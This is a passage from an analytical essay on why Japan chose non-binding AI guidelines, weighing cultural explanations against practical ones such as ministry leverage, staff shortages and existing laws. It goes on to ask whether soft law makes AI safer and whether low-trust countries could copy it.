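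In all five places, then, the software company or its customer makes the first check on the hiring tool. The places differ more in whether anyone later asks for the records and whether anyone can punish a false one.

### Who credits Japanese culture

Some experts attribute Japan's choice of soft law to its culture. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in a series by Japanese scholars, argues that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics that future AI will threaten humanity. It links this to religion and to the friendlier robots of Japanese popular culture. It also suggests that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses accept non-binding norms as part of how government and industry deal with each other.

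Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft the government's AI guidelines for business, also argues in Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* that Japanese companies often obey the government even when a rule isn't binding. She adds that they fear the shame of making mistakes, so strict laws would have stopped them from trying new things. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

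These people know the system well, and one of them helped to build it, but none of them gives a figure for how many companies follow the AI guidelines. Parts of the account also look doubtful. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, cites many citizens' anxiety about AI risks as part of the background to the law, though the Japanese may still worry less than Europeans.

Calling Japan a high-trust society is also misleading unless one specifies whom people trust. In the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 wave, about a third of Japanese respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with roughly three-quarters of Danes. South Koreans answered much as the Japanese did, but their parliament passed an AI law with fines. Denmark and Greece are both bound by the EU's AI Act, though Greeks trust strangers far less than Danes do. General trust is therefore a poor predictor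 of which countries chose soft law for AI.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought outsiders misread Japanese cooperation, which he argued depends heavily on lasting relationships in which people can watch and sanction one another. In experiments published in 1988, Japanese students contributed less than American students to a shared pool when nobody could punish free riders. If he was right, Japanese companies that comply with guidance are subject to informal checks that foreigners find hard to see, rather than being trusted to go unchecked.

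### Other explanations for soft law

Japanese ministries have often had ways to pressure companies into following their advice. In 1965 the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal defied the industry ministry's guidance to cut its output, and the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal (Chalmers Johnson, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, 1982). A 1993 law forbids officials from treating a company worse for ignoring their guidance, but a company that needs the same ministry's approval next year may still prefer to comply.

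Guidance works similarly in countries with very different cultures. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI in 2026, and Schwab and colleagues report that it is binding law in practice because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. They think guidance from a financial regulator has force because firms already answer to that regulator. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

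Japan also had economic reasons to avoid penalties. Transformer reports that the country is expected to be short almost 800,000 IT workers by 2030. It also cites a government survey in which only 23.7% of Japanese companies planned to use AI actively, compared with 39.2% in the United States and 48.5% in China. A government that wants hesitant companies to adopt AI has a reason to leave out fines, whether or not it trusts them.

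CSIS gives reasons that have little to do with values. It says that Japan's legal system makes it difficult to regulate a technology before it has caused harm, and that laws are too rigid to keep up. Few officials understand AI, since civil servants usually stay for life and the Cabinet Office borrows its experts from other ministries for short periods. Demanding a developer's safety tests is of little use if officials can't judge them. The government has since tried to build this expertise. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that publishes briefings on AI policy, reports that the government wants its AI safety institute to grow towards 200 staff.

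Existing laws also cover much of what people fear from AI. Japan regulates AI in finance, medicine and driving through the rules for those fields. A supermarket that rejected women because of their sex would break Japan's equal employment law, whether a recruiter or a hiring tool had ranked them. Japan's AI law has no fines, but this leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, although someone still has to discover the discrimination.

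These explanations are compatible, and no study has separated them, but they imply different responses when the risks change. A deep cultural preference should change slowly. Japan went from a law without penalties to a draft with penalties in eighteen months, while AI-assisted cyberattacks were increasing and some companies weren't answering questions. That fits the practical explanations better.

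Someone who believes in the cultural explanation could reply that the draft seems to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are foreign and outside the relationships that make guidance work. This is reasonable, and the draft does keep the voluntary system for everyone else. But if so, the system depends on relationships between particular companies and particular ministries, and Daihatsu had such a relationship when it rigged its tests.

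### Whether any of these systems produces safer AI

Nobody seems to have shown that one of these systems makes AI safer than another. Schwab and colleagues compared what the rules require rather than their effects. The main duties in the EU, Korea and Japan are either very recent or still to come. Even later, it will be hard to compare the systems' effects on safety, because the same few models are sold almost everywhere. If people in Tokyo and Berlin use the same chatbot, its training is the same in both places, however much Japanese and German law differ.

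A country can also benefit from checks performed in other countries. Switzerland has only one instrument in the mapping, which an expert reviewer attributes to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. If a developer makes its model safer to satisfy European rules and sells the same version in Switzerland, the Swiss are safer without having passed a law. Japan's guidelines might look successful for the same reason. Legal scholars disagree about how often this happens. A developer can, at little expense, keep the model the same and send full safety documentation only to European customers. But most measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would be expensive.

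Incident counts don't help much in comparing countries. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but those totals rise with AI use and press attention as well as with danger. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no requirement of their own to report serious AI incidents, so a ranking based on official reports would favor them.

CNA reports that, according to xAI, Grok now checks where a user is and refuses to make pictures of people in revealing clothes in places whose law forbids them. If so, binding law changed what Grok did in some countries while polite requests in Japan were still unanswered. This is only a little evidence, because xAI didn't name the places and was describing its own conduct. The case also concerns a visible output, which a police officer could check by typing a request.

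A better test will be possible when the EU's duties for hiring tools take effect, which is due in December 2027. Neighbouring countries such as Britain and Switzerland have no equivalent. Researchers could send the same invented CVs to tools on sale in each country before and after that date, and compare how often the tools rate women below equally qualified men. If tools improved equally everywhere, the law might have made no difference, or makers might be selling one version across Europe. Researchers would also need to test tools sold only outside the EU to distinguish these explanations.

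### Copying the Japanese approach where trust is low

Some experts think other countries could copy Japan. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Transformer that Japan's approach could spread to countries where safety is an important part of the culture. Yoshinaga recommends soft law to countries with young AI industries that lack the staff and money to enforce a binding law. Soft law is cheap for companies and easy to update, and it could help build shared norms.

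Her argument is strongest where the alternative is a strict law that nobody enforces. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the mapping, and both bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Neither bill has passed, and passing them wouldn't supply the auditors. But the same staff shortage weakens soft law, since officials who can't examine a developer won't notice when it ignores their advice.

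Soft law also misses some of the people it most needs to reach. CSIS warns that guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized companies, and that malicious users won't follow them. Foreign developers may also decline to take part. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary AI code carries little weight because major frontier developers haven't signed it. Most countries are in the same position or a weaker one, since they have no frontier developer of their own and their markets are too small for the threat of denying access to give them much leverage.

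Where trust is low, informal pressure creates another problem, which the Japanese system partly avoids. Such pressure usually leaves little record, so citizens can't tell whether an official warned a company, was bribed by it or did nothing. A Chilean expert who favours guidance from sector regulators accepts that such guidance has a democratic deficit. In a country where people already suspect officials of favouritism, a private warning to a developer could confirm the suspicion even if the official handled it well. Publishing each request and each company's answer would reduce the problem and cost very little. It would also bring back the public naming that Japan's guidelines left out.

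Even a strict law depends on honest officials, because someone has to decide whom to inspect and fine. A country with weak institutions may therefore do better to start with checks that leave officials little discretion. It could require developers to publish the results of a standard test that any university can repeat, or accept tests carried out by a more trusted foreign body.

Procurement rules are probably the part of the Japanese system that other countries could copy most easily. Under a 2026 guideline, Japanese government bodies complete check sheets when they buy generative AI, and they verify the system before release and again after a major update to the underlying model. A supplier that refuses these checks loses the sale. Schwab and colleagues point out that the requirements bind only companies that sell to the government. But almost every government buys software, and a contract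 works the same way whether or not the buyer and seller trust each other.
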